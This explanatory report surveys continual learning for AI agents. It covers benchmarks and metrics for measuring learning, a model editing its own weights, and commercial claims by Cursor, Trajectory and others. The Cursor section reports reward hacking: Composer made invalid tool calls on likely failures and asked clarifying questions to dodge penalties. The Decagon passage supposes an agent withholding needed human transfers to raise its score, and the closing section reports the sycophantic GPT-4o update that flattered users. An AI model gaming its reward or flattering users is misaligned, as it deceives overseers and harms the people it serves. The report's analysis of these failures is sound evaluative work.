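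The experiment closest to an agent's work used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Before training, a model with 8 billion weights never completed a chain of three or more steps. After training on successful traces from a stronger agent, it completed 40% of the three-step chains but only 6.7% of the ten-step chains. A larger model with 32 billion weights improved from 32.4% to 46.5% on the three-step chains by keeping a written playbook. Training can therefore give a small, cheap model a skill it lacked, but this model learned by imitating a stronger agent, and a business that already has the stronger agent might prefer to use it.

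On this evidence, the refund rule belongs in a memory store. Training is worthwhile when the agent has the right information but still acts badly, for instance by not checking its work or giving in to a persistent customer, and the harness can't enforce the right behaviour.

### A model that edited its own weights

In all the methods above, a training program calculates the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, the model changes them itself. This goes further than Zweiger, Pari and colleagues' *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), in which a model writes its own training material and then trains on it in the usual way. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to maths problems, access to its own weights, and the ability to write code that changed them and to test the result. In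 eight sessions, it submitted an edit three times and withdrew its edit five times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting throughout the model and raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Fewer answers then ran on until they hit the length limit, so the edit was closer to repairing a fault than to teaching the model a job. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The experiment also covered only one family of models, and the smaller ones either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, reported on 26 November that it had found no independent replication.

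## Benchmarks that measure learning rather than ability

The experiments described so far used different tasks, feedback and comparisons, so a firm can't use them to rank the agents it might buy. Benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, but most of them treat each task as a fresh start and count how many the agent solves, which measures ability rather than learning. An agent that gets 80% of the shop's refund cases right in both its first and tenth weeks has learned nothing, even though it scores higher than one that improves from 40% to 65% over the same period. A stronger model may improve less than a weaker one because it starts closer to the maximum score.

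A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the tasks may have become easier. For example, product returns in spring may be simpler than those after Christmas, in which case even an agent with no memory would score higher in spring.

### Gain over a stateless baseline

A tester can separate learning from ability by running the same agent twice on the same cases. In one run the agent keeps what it learns. In the other, the tester clears its memory before every case, or restores its original weights if it learns by changing them. An agent that starts every case afresh in this way is a stateless baseline. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on case t as the difference between the two rewards:

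gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(without memory)

A hard case lowers the reward both with and without earlier experience, so the difference between the two measures what that experience contributed. If the shop's agent gets 55 of 100 cases right with its notes and 40 without them, its gain is 15 percentage points.

An agent that already gets 90% right can't gain 15 points. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

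normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

For the shop's agent this is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. An agent that rises from 80% to 85% also scores 0.25, because it made a quarter of the improvement it could have made. The measure has a precedent in education research, in a survey of test results from 6,000 physics students.

A buyer needs to know how much learning improves an agent's score to decide whether the learning system is worth its extra cost. The buyer also needs the final score, because an agent that reaches 85% will serve customers better than one that reaches 55%, however much either has learned.

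### A worked example

Gain doesn't show whether learning one job has made the agent worse at another. To find out, a tester has to repeat the tests for every job after each stage of learning. Suppose the shop teaches its agent refunds, then exchanges, then customs cases, and measures its accuracy on all three after each stage. The top row of the table is for a frozen agent with the same model and no notes.

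| | Refunds | Exchanges | Customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After learning refunds | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| After learning exchanges | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| After learning customs | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

**Final average accuracy** is the mean of the last row:

(0.45 + 0.65 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.617

The plain average measures how well the agent works for the shop now, provided that the three kinds of case are equally common. If 80% of the cases are refunds and 10% are of each other kind, the agent's accuracy over a normal week is only 0.50. With the same weighting, its accuracy was 0.545 when it had learned only refunds. The two later stages therefore made the agent worse for this shop, although the plain average rose at every stage.

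**Backward transfer**, the average change on earlier jobs since the agent learned them, is

[(0.45 − 0.60) + (0.65 − 0.70)] / 2 = −0.10

This average loss of 10 points is a reason for the shop to retest old work whenever it teaches the agent something new. Refunds had the largest loss, 15 points, which the average doesn't show.

**Forward transfer**, the average head start that earlier lessons give on the next job, is

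[(0.35 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.075

This figure matters to a shop that plans to add many more jobs, because a larger head start may mean fewer corrections from its staff. The figure doesn't measure how fast the agent learns once it starts the new job.

**Improvement over the frozen agent** is the final average minus the mean of the top row, 0.617 − 0.333 = 0.283. It measures the net gain from all the teaching. Just after learning each job, the agent scored on average 0.35 higher on it than the frozen agent, and later forgetting reduced that gain by 0.067.

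None of these numbers is enough on its own. An agent that learns nothing scores perfectly on forgetting, with a backward transfer of zero. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) compares two versions of one method that each learned four text tasks in turn. The version designed to learn new material averaged 76.1% at the end, with average forgetting of 0.40 points. The version designed to protect old abilities averaged 70.7%, with forgetting of 0.27 points. A buyer who compared only forgetting would therefore choose the agent that scored five points lower. On a second sequence, which included images, the protective version was slightly better on both measures.

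*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark design for coding agents, adds a composite score that combines plasticity and stability. A single score makes ranking easier, but someone has to choose the weights, and a shop that rarely changes its rules would want different ones from a shop that changes them every month.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It has six tasks, each a sequence of related cases with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working on the cases. They invented or disguised these patterns so that a stronger model would not know them from its training.

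In the database task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. Nobody tells it that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, or that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of queries left unused, so a correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. A wrong answer scores zero. After question 20, the database gets a new column with updated electronics prices, but the old column stays in place, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes will keep reading outdated prices without any error message.

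| Task | Cases | What the agent can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Layout and quirks of the data | Correct answers with few queries |
| Bugs in two code libraries | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map of occupied frequencies |
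| Disease studies | 20 | Factors behind survival in five differently biased studies | Better predictions than the study's own average |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate five-year forecasts |

Two or three specialists reviewed whether each task was realistic and whether experience should help with it. The researchers then tested 12 systems built on five models, without updating any model's weights. The simplest kept the full history of the task in the model's input. Others kept a notepad, used the memory product Mem0 to extract and retrieve facts, or maintained a playbook with a method called ACE. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding harnesses, ran one long conversation per task and compressed it as it grew.

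The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the same 12 systems on 25 November 2026. Some of its figures differ from the June paper's. Reward in this table means performance relative to GPT-5.4 without memory, so a negative figure means that a system did worse with its memory than GPT-5.4 did with none.

| Memory | Model | Reward, June | Reward, November | Gain, June | Gain, November |
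|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 19.6% | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
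| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | −7.6% | 6.2% | 3.6% |

Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. In the June figures for the two notepad systems, GPT-5.4 earned more reward than Sonnet but learned less than half as much, so reward alone is a misleading measure of learning. In the November figures, Sonnet leads on both measures. The order in the middle of the table is a weak guide for buyers.

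The best system learned the sales and radio tasks clearly and early. On the database task, much of its gain came from the agent without memory often scoring zero, rather than from the agent with memory continuing to improve. It learned very little in the other three tasks. In the disease studies, false correlations seem to have misled every system. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents kept wrong early beliefs about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

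Each system's gain has two parts. Stability is the gain on the first case after conditions change, when only old knowledge can help, and plasticity is the gain on the cases that follow. In the shop, stability would be the gain on the first return after the Christmas extension begins, and plasticity would be the gain on the rest of that season's returns. Sonnet with a notepad kept the most old knowledge but adapted less well. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so they gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

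The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Its results support this for ACE, which learned little and, at $63 per run, cost more than any other system. The results for Mem0 are mixed. With the same model, it matched the full history on gain in June and beat it in November, but earned less reward both times. The comparison also favours full histories because the sequences are short, whereas an agent serving 200 customers a day would soon fill its context window.

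*SCLATE* (2026) tested memory over 30 simulated workdays with ten models. With every model, all memory configurations scored higher than the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Memory therefore looks worth having, but any system added to the built-in memory needs to be tested separately.

Snorkel AI also reports that when Anthropic released its Fable model, it used Continual Learning Bench to show that Fable outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet. Snorkel gives no scores, but attributes the result to training the model to extract general rules and manage its own memory. The text of Anthropic's launch announcement describes a different test, the card game Slay the Spire, in which a persistent set of files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Comparing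 gains is the right way to measure learning, but without the underlying scores a reader can't tell whether Fable improved by three points or thirty. Fable also reached the final act three times as often, which could reflect greater skill at the game as much as better learning.

### Controlling how tasks are related

An agent can fail to improve because it learns badly or because the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, including NeoCognition's Yu Su, designed the benchmark in *AGENTCL* (2026) to separate these explanations. It compares ordinary sequences, where nothing guarantees that experience will be reusable, with controlled sequences, where later tasks can draw on earlier ones.

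For the shop, an ordinary sequence might be 100 randomly chosen cases. In a controlled sequence, case 10 might show that parcels from Norway incur a handling fee, and case 30 might require the agent to deduct that fee from a refund. If the agent gets case 30 wrong, it has failed to keep, find or apply the lesson.

Shu and colleagues tested agents with several kinds of written memory on coding, research and language reasoning tasks. Their own design, MemProbe, stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences. The memory designs were hard to tell apart on ordinary task sequences, but controlled sequences showed much more clearly which ones took in new information. Memory often helped only a little, and sometimes made the agent worse, both on ordinary sequences and on new tasks outside the sequence.

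A vendor could make a memory system look more useful than it is by testing it only on closely related tasks. An ordinary sequence of tasks, however, can make a good system look useless. A firm should first use a controlled sequence to check that an agent can learn, then test it on a sample of the firm's own cases in their natural order to see how often learning helps.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends measuring an agent's learning in three ways and cites AgentCL as an example. The agent's score on its first pass through the tasks shows how well it acquires lessons. A second pass through the same tasks with the memory locked shows whether it can reuse those lessons, and new tasks show whether they transfer. Without the lock, the agent could keep taking notes and might learn the answers during the test.

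### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, comes closer to office work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses its list to explain a faulty counter. It then adapts a fix to the old design, prepares the evidence for a security review and writes error notices for customers. The agent works with real files and simulated applications such as email and GitHub.

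An automatic grader checks each submission against about 27 requirements, and the agent passes only if the submission meets all of them. The experiment put 17 combinations of a model and a harness through the whole exam twice. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each harness could carry notes from one ladder to the next. In one run, the agent could submit each assignment only once, while in the other, after a failure, it was shown which category of requirement it had missed and could submit again.

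| Harness and model | Assignments passed, one submission | Assignments passed, feedback and second try | Ladders completed, feedback and second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |

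Feedback and a second try raised the median combination by 5.3 points. Sonnet 5 improved much more than Opus 5, although Opus remained ahead. The extra help benefited Qwen3.8-Max only early in the ladders and didn't increase the number of ladders it completed. Across all combinations, the median pass rate fell from 62.5% on the first assignment to 8.3% on the fifth.

These results are impressive as a test of professional work but are weak evidence of learning. An agent that never learns and passes 75% of the assignments it reaches would complete 0.75⁵ = 24% of the ladders. It would pass 46% of all assignments, counting those it never reached as failures, as the exam does. Opus 5 completed 23% and passed 48%. Opus 5 may still have learned something, because later assignments have more requirements and an agent might need to learn to keep passing at the same rate, but the scores would look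 much the same whether or not it did.

The benefit of the second try is also ambiguous, because it might come from the feedback or simply from having another attempt. According to the paper, its comparison tests both together, and measuring retained knowledge would take a separate run in which the tester resets the harness before each task. Continual Learning Bench includes such a run as its stateless baseline.

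The strict grading could also distort the scores. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements in a sample. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every requirement, a flawless submission with 27 requirements would pass only 0.969²⁷ = 43% of the time. The true rate is probably much higher, since grading mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous requirements and some wrongly pass bad work. Still, agreement on whole assignments would be more informative than agreement on single requirements.

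The choice of harness strongly affected exam results. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the run with feedback, and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. *SCLATE* found a similar difference for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 59.8% under Hermes and 46.0% under Claude Code. The paper attributes this to Hermes's tools for managing skills and a rule that makes the agent verify its work after using a tool. The difference was smaller or reversed for most of the other models, so a firm should test the model and the harness together.

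### Comparing agents with people

NeoCognition claims that its agents learn as people do, and checking this requires tests that people also take. The best-known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games, whereas the best model when the test launched in March 2026 scored about 0.5%.

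Models have caught up quickly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites the higher figure and calls the test saturated. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. The higher score shows what the model can do with a harness built around it, which may be closer to what a customer buys.

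An agent that can work out an unknown game has an ability any new employee needs. But it has to remember what it discovers only until the game ends. The game also responds to every move, whereas a shop may not learn of a wrong refund until weeks later. To test for lasting learning, a tester could clear the session, give the agent other games for several days, and then have it replay the first game with only the notes it chose to keep. People could take the same test without notes, though they would forget some of the rules.

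There is much less evidence about people and agents learning the same job. Specialists wrote or reviewed the tasks in Continual Learning Bench and Continual Learning Exam, but these projects report scores only for agents. Snorkel AI is preparing human baselines for some of its tasks. Without human baselines, it is hard to say whether a gain of 25% is poor. To reach the maximum in the database task, an agent must answer every question without any exploratory queries, which no person could do on an unknown database. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows all the opponents' strategies from the start, whereas a person would have to lose some hands to discover them.

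Nobody can clear an employee's memory before each case, so a study of human gain could compare different people instead. Some employees would work through cases 1 to 40, a group of newcomers would receive only case 40, and the human gain would be the difference between the two groups' average scores on that case. The study would need enough people to even out differences in talent, and it would have to give them and the agent the same documents and corrections. Otherwise, the employees might show a larger gain than the agent only because they had better materials.

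### Ways in which results can mislead

The order of the tasks can help or harm an agent. The stateless baseline corrects for hard cases, but not for a lucky order in which the agent learns each lesson just before needing it. Asawa and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging five runs and shuffling the cases wherever the task allowed. *Continual Learning Exam* used a single fixed order. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains by increasing difficulty, so an agent's score could stay level even while it learned a great deal. In its experiments, working through the tasks in sequence generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain.

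The baseline also varies by chance. Continual Learning Bench ran it only once for each system and task, on the reasoning that order can't affect an agent without memory. But language models often give different answers to the same question, and a baseline run that scored low by chance would make the gain look larger. The published margins of error therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

**Leaked answers** can raise or lower a gain. The coding task in Continual Learning Bench uses real bugs from public projects whose fixes have been online for years. A model that saw those fixes in training would do well even without memory and so have less to learn, which might be one reason the measured gain was so small. A leak through the memory store raises the gain instead. The poker task deals the same cards in every run, so an agent that kept its notes from an earlier run could know which cards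 were coming. Testers should begin each run with an empty store.

**Tuning on the test sequence** is harder to detect. A vendor can try 50 ways of writing and retrieving notes on the same tasks and publish the best result, which will be partly luck. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) studied repeated automatic improvement of agents on a set of command-line tasks. The improvements built on one another only when the procedure also checked for regressions, which discouraged shortcuts that don't generalise. A buyer can protect itself by asking the vendor to freeze all settings, then testing the agent on recent cases the vendor has never seen.

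**Repeated tasks** let an agent score well by copying earlier answers. In the banking experiment described earlier, the agents' lessons helped mainly with the tasks that had produced them. That may be enough for a shop that gets many identical questions. To test whether the agent has learned the rule itself, the tester has to change the details, for example by teaching the agent with a coat delivered in March and then asking about a lamp delivered in May.

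**Short sequences** miss slow problems, such as the gradual build-up of duplicate and outdated notes. The six tasks in Continual Learning Bench contain only 301 cases in total. Longer tests are expensive. One run of Continual Learning Exam with Opus 5 and feedback cost $721. Length doesn't help if the tester measures performance only at the end, because the agent might have forgotten a rule in the second week and relearned it in the fourth. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* considers a short test stronger evidence if it measures the same skill before the lesson, just after it, and again after a controlled update. The shop could run that test in an afternoon.

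## Company claims and reports from products in use

A popular coding product can handle more requests in a second than there are cases in all of Continual Learning Bench. Companies that train agents on live use therefore have evidence that no benchmark can supply, including evidence from users who lose time or money when an agent gets something wrong. But each company chooses which figures to publish, benefits when they look good, and rarely runs a frozen copy of its agent alongside the learning one for comparison. In June, RELAI (2026), a start-up that turns agents' failures into tests and fixes, reported raising one financial agent's "validation score" from 39% to 80%. Outsiders can't judge that gain without knowing which tasks the score covers and what the client's own engineers could have done with the same list of failures.

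### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has described its live training in unusual detail. It started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, over 400 million times a day if one counts the requests on which it stays silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned programmers' reactions into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Training can give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and nothing when Tab shows none. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

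0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training encourages Tab to show the likely suggestions and hold back the rest. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The method works properly only on reactions to the current version, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

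Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated practice was not enough because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs the agent. In live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs automatic tests for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, and the post does not mention a person approving each release.

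Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. This is better evidence than most companies offer, because easier tasks can't explain a difference between groups tested at the same time. But Cursor doesn't report the number of users or a margin of error, and faster replies alone might have reduced the complaints. The gains are also averages over many programmers, so they suggest that Composer got slightly better at coding in general, whereas Su's claim concerns the rules of a single workplace. Cursor says it is still exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

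Live training also rewarded some behaviour that Cursor didn't want, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call, and it learned to do so on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the change in the editing rate and altered the reward.

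Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks don't work for long in live use, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but designing such a reward is the hardest part, and in both cases the reward fell short. Cursor says it caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, not through complaints. A company that didn't track how often its agent edits code could have released many more versions before anyone noticed the pattern.

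RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning tool, describes a similar loop that another group built from accepted and rejected outputs. This makes the design more credible but doesn't confirm Cursor's figures, which outsiders can't reproduce without Cursor's traffic. Live feedback also hasn't replaced simulated practice. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the later Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so a better Composer is not in itself evidence that learning from users works.

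### Trajectory's weekly updates

Ronak Malde, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks loops like Cursor's are a core reason AI coding products became popular so quickly. In May 2026 he and two co-founders launched Trajectory to sell the technique to companies in other fields. According to WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, investors put in $15 million at a $115 million valuation. Its early customers included Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and the sales company Clay. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* also lists Rogo, which works in finance.

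Trajectory starts from an open-weight model, which a company can download and retrain. For Decagon, which builds customer support agents, it records cases where the agent fell short, such as when a customer tried to return something and ended up talking to a human. It trains a new version on those cases as often as every week.

In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a talk to software companies, co-founder Arjun Karanam says thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are very noisy signals, since people tend to accept whatever a coding agent does and discover the damage several changes later. He prefers edits, undone changes and retries, which can also show the right answer. The banking experiment in *Learning on the Job* supports his view.

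The Decagon example has a risk similar to the one with Composer's clarifying questions. If training counts every transfer to a human as a failure, the agent can improve its score by not transferring customers who need a person. A support company would have to check separately that its agent still transfers these customers.

Another difficulty is that many software companies have promised not to train on their customers' data. Karanam's answer is to train on synthetic data that resembles it. This may protect privacy, but it also means the agent learns less directly from its experience. For example, a rule that appears in only three real refund cases could easily be missing from the synthetic data.

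*Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era*, by Baseten, which runs Trajectory's models, describes how an update goes from training to release. A training run produces a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. Software merges the adapter into the base model, checks the merged version for faults, and puts it online beside the old one. The two versions share live traffic, and the new one takes over only if it performs better. The system logs which version gave each answer. The whole process takes about an hour.

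Baseten says new versions arrive hourly, while WIRED reported weekly updates at launch. Both could be true if most versions are experiments that never go live. Trajectory's *The Platform for Continual Learning* promises that no version goes live until it passes the customer's own tests and approval workflow, and few customers could review an update every hour.

Trajectory claims that its models beat those of the leading laboratories on the narrow tasks that matter most to a customer. The customers quoted on its website are more cautious and give no figures. Clay's chief executive calls continual learning a research direction, and says his company is testing a model and has seen examples of it learning from mistakes. A Decagon engineer describes joint work on measuring how well people can steer a trained model. He says companies often claim that their models are steerable but rarely define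 this precisely.

The most specific result comes from Harvey's benchmark of legal tasks. ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026) reports that Trajectory trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra for these tasks in under 24 hours. On tasks kept out of training, the share it completed in full rose from zero to 5.8%. Trajectory says this places the model between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and that it met 83% of the individual requirements. ZenML also reports that the model costs at least ten times less to run than the closed models. The separate test tasks make this a reasonable test of the training method, but the model learned from tasks and worked examples prepared by experts, not from lawyers using a product. The result is therefore not evidence that a deployed agent learns from its work. Harvey has also trained a legal model with another supplier,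 Fireworks, again using prepared tasks.

WIRED notes that critics could deny that this is continual learning, because Trajectory's models update only once a week. Co-founder Michael Elabd replied that the company was just getting started and wanted to reach daily updates, and perhaps one after every interaction. His reply accepts the criticism of the product as it was then, but the product does meet the broad definition, because the changes last and come from the agent's own work. The delay between updates still matters in practice. If four of the shop's customers a day run into the same refund error, up to 28 will encounter it during a weekly cycle, compared with about one during a five-hour cycle. A note in a memory store could prevent the error for the next customer.

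More frequent updates would not remove every obstacle. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), based on a talk by Malde, lists unstable training and "hint leakage" among the problems of self-distillation on long tasks. In hint leakage, the student copy of the model may learn to behave as if it had seen the teacher's hint. According to the job site Simplify, Trajectory has raised 55 million dollars in total, 40 million more than at launch.

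### Noeri and Devotion AI Labs

Two newer companies promise more but have published less. Noeri, led by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, announced 110 million dollars of funding in November 2026. Its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, advertises agents that learn from every task, failure and correction. These agents are supposed to build their own tools and train their own models, so both the harness and the weights would change. Noeri doesn't say there how often these changes happen or who approves them, and it names no customers and reports no results. It says it measures quality and cost on each client's own traffic instead of a public benchmark, which is the right measure for the client but gives other buyers nothing to compare.

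Devotion AI Labs, which Tech.eu profiled in December 2026, uses small "Conditioning Models" that learn how an organisation works and improve each prompt before it reaches a large model, which stays unchanged. Co-founder Kevin Li argues that searching a firm's documents is often not enough because the answer may not be in them, leaving a large model to guess, for example, which of five conflicting data sources the finance team trusts. He also argues that repeatedly training a large model costs too much when policies keep changing, and that small models can change continuously.

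The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and the finance team's preference is the same kind of unwritten rule that the online shop has. But Devotion so far reports only "commercial discussions" with large European companies. Its co-founder Ian Murrin says that clients own their data and that Devotion keeps its retraining techniques. A client that left might therefore lose the means to update its model. The best support for Noeri's and Devotion's claims would be independent tests of their agents against a frozen agent, but none have been published yet.

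### The dispute over "fake" continual learning

Many companies sell maps of a client's data for agents to consult. Murrin objects to calling this learning, because "a map is stored, not learned". When an expert corrects the agent, he argues, the map gains an entry but the model gets no better at the work. The news site The Information was harsher in an article headed "Don't Get Tricked By Fake 'Continual Learning'". According to a summary in the blog post *The Reality of 'Continual Learning'*, the article says that many start-ups advertising continual learning merely save users' preferences and retrieve them later. It also criticises test-time training, whose adjustments soon disappear.

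Others make the same distinction for different reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves the term for changes to the weights because they are harder to undo. The investment firm a16z shares Su's view that learning requires compression, but wants the model to do the compressing. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory finetuning, was less strict when the host of Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* asked her whether a separate memory counts. Her company, Engram, trains knowledge into weights, but she expects the tools to come together.

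Thomson Reuters uses "Continual Learning" for further training of open-weight models. This training changes the weights, but a developer can do it without using any experience from a deployed agent, so the name may not fit.

The commercial reply is that buyers want lasting improvement and needn't care where it is stored. Karanam comes closest to making this argument, though he is a seller, not a buyer. He compares the choice to saving a file, which people now do without thinking about which part of the computer's memory or disk will hold it. He wants agents' lessons to work the same way, with software choosing between weights, harness and context. He sensibly suggests using the harness for a fact such as a company's removal from the stock exchange or one user's dislike of a feature, and training the model to correct a tool call that fails for everyone.

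The reply is right that an agent can learn by storing records, as the banking agents' written lessons showed. A buyer can test any product, wherever it keeps its records, by comparing it with a version that retains nothing between tasks. If the two behave alike, the agent hasn't learned.

However, the comparison with files does not hold when an agent has learned a bad lesson. A computer returns the same file whether it is stored in memory or on disk, but a supervisor can remove a bad lesson far more easily from a notes file than from the model's weights. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask where an agent stores its lessons, even if they care only about results.

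In the blog post's other example, an employee might repeatedly tell an agent that he is the chief executive. If the agent learned this, he could obtain salary records. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, therefore keeps a graph that defines who has authority to make updates. The trick could work whether the agent stores what it learns in notes or in its weights, and it is much harder to prevent in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

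### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT was already a service of that size when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users' feedback helped to make the new version sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which rate replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

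A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a plan to resign and put all his savings into a friend's business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the signal from clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for a tenth of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely even though each reply's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

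OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the update were mostly encouraging. Its automatic tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but those who objected were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable test results and launched the update.

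The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same clicks as the new reward. A model that training has made more pleasing will also please the people in the test. Cursor's A/B test may have a milder form of this weakness, since it measures how often users keep edits and send dissatisfied messages, which is probably close to what Composer's training rewards. A check is more informative if it measures something the training didn't reward, such as whether the code still works a month later.

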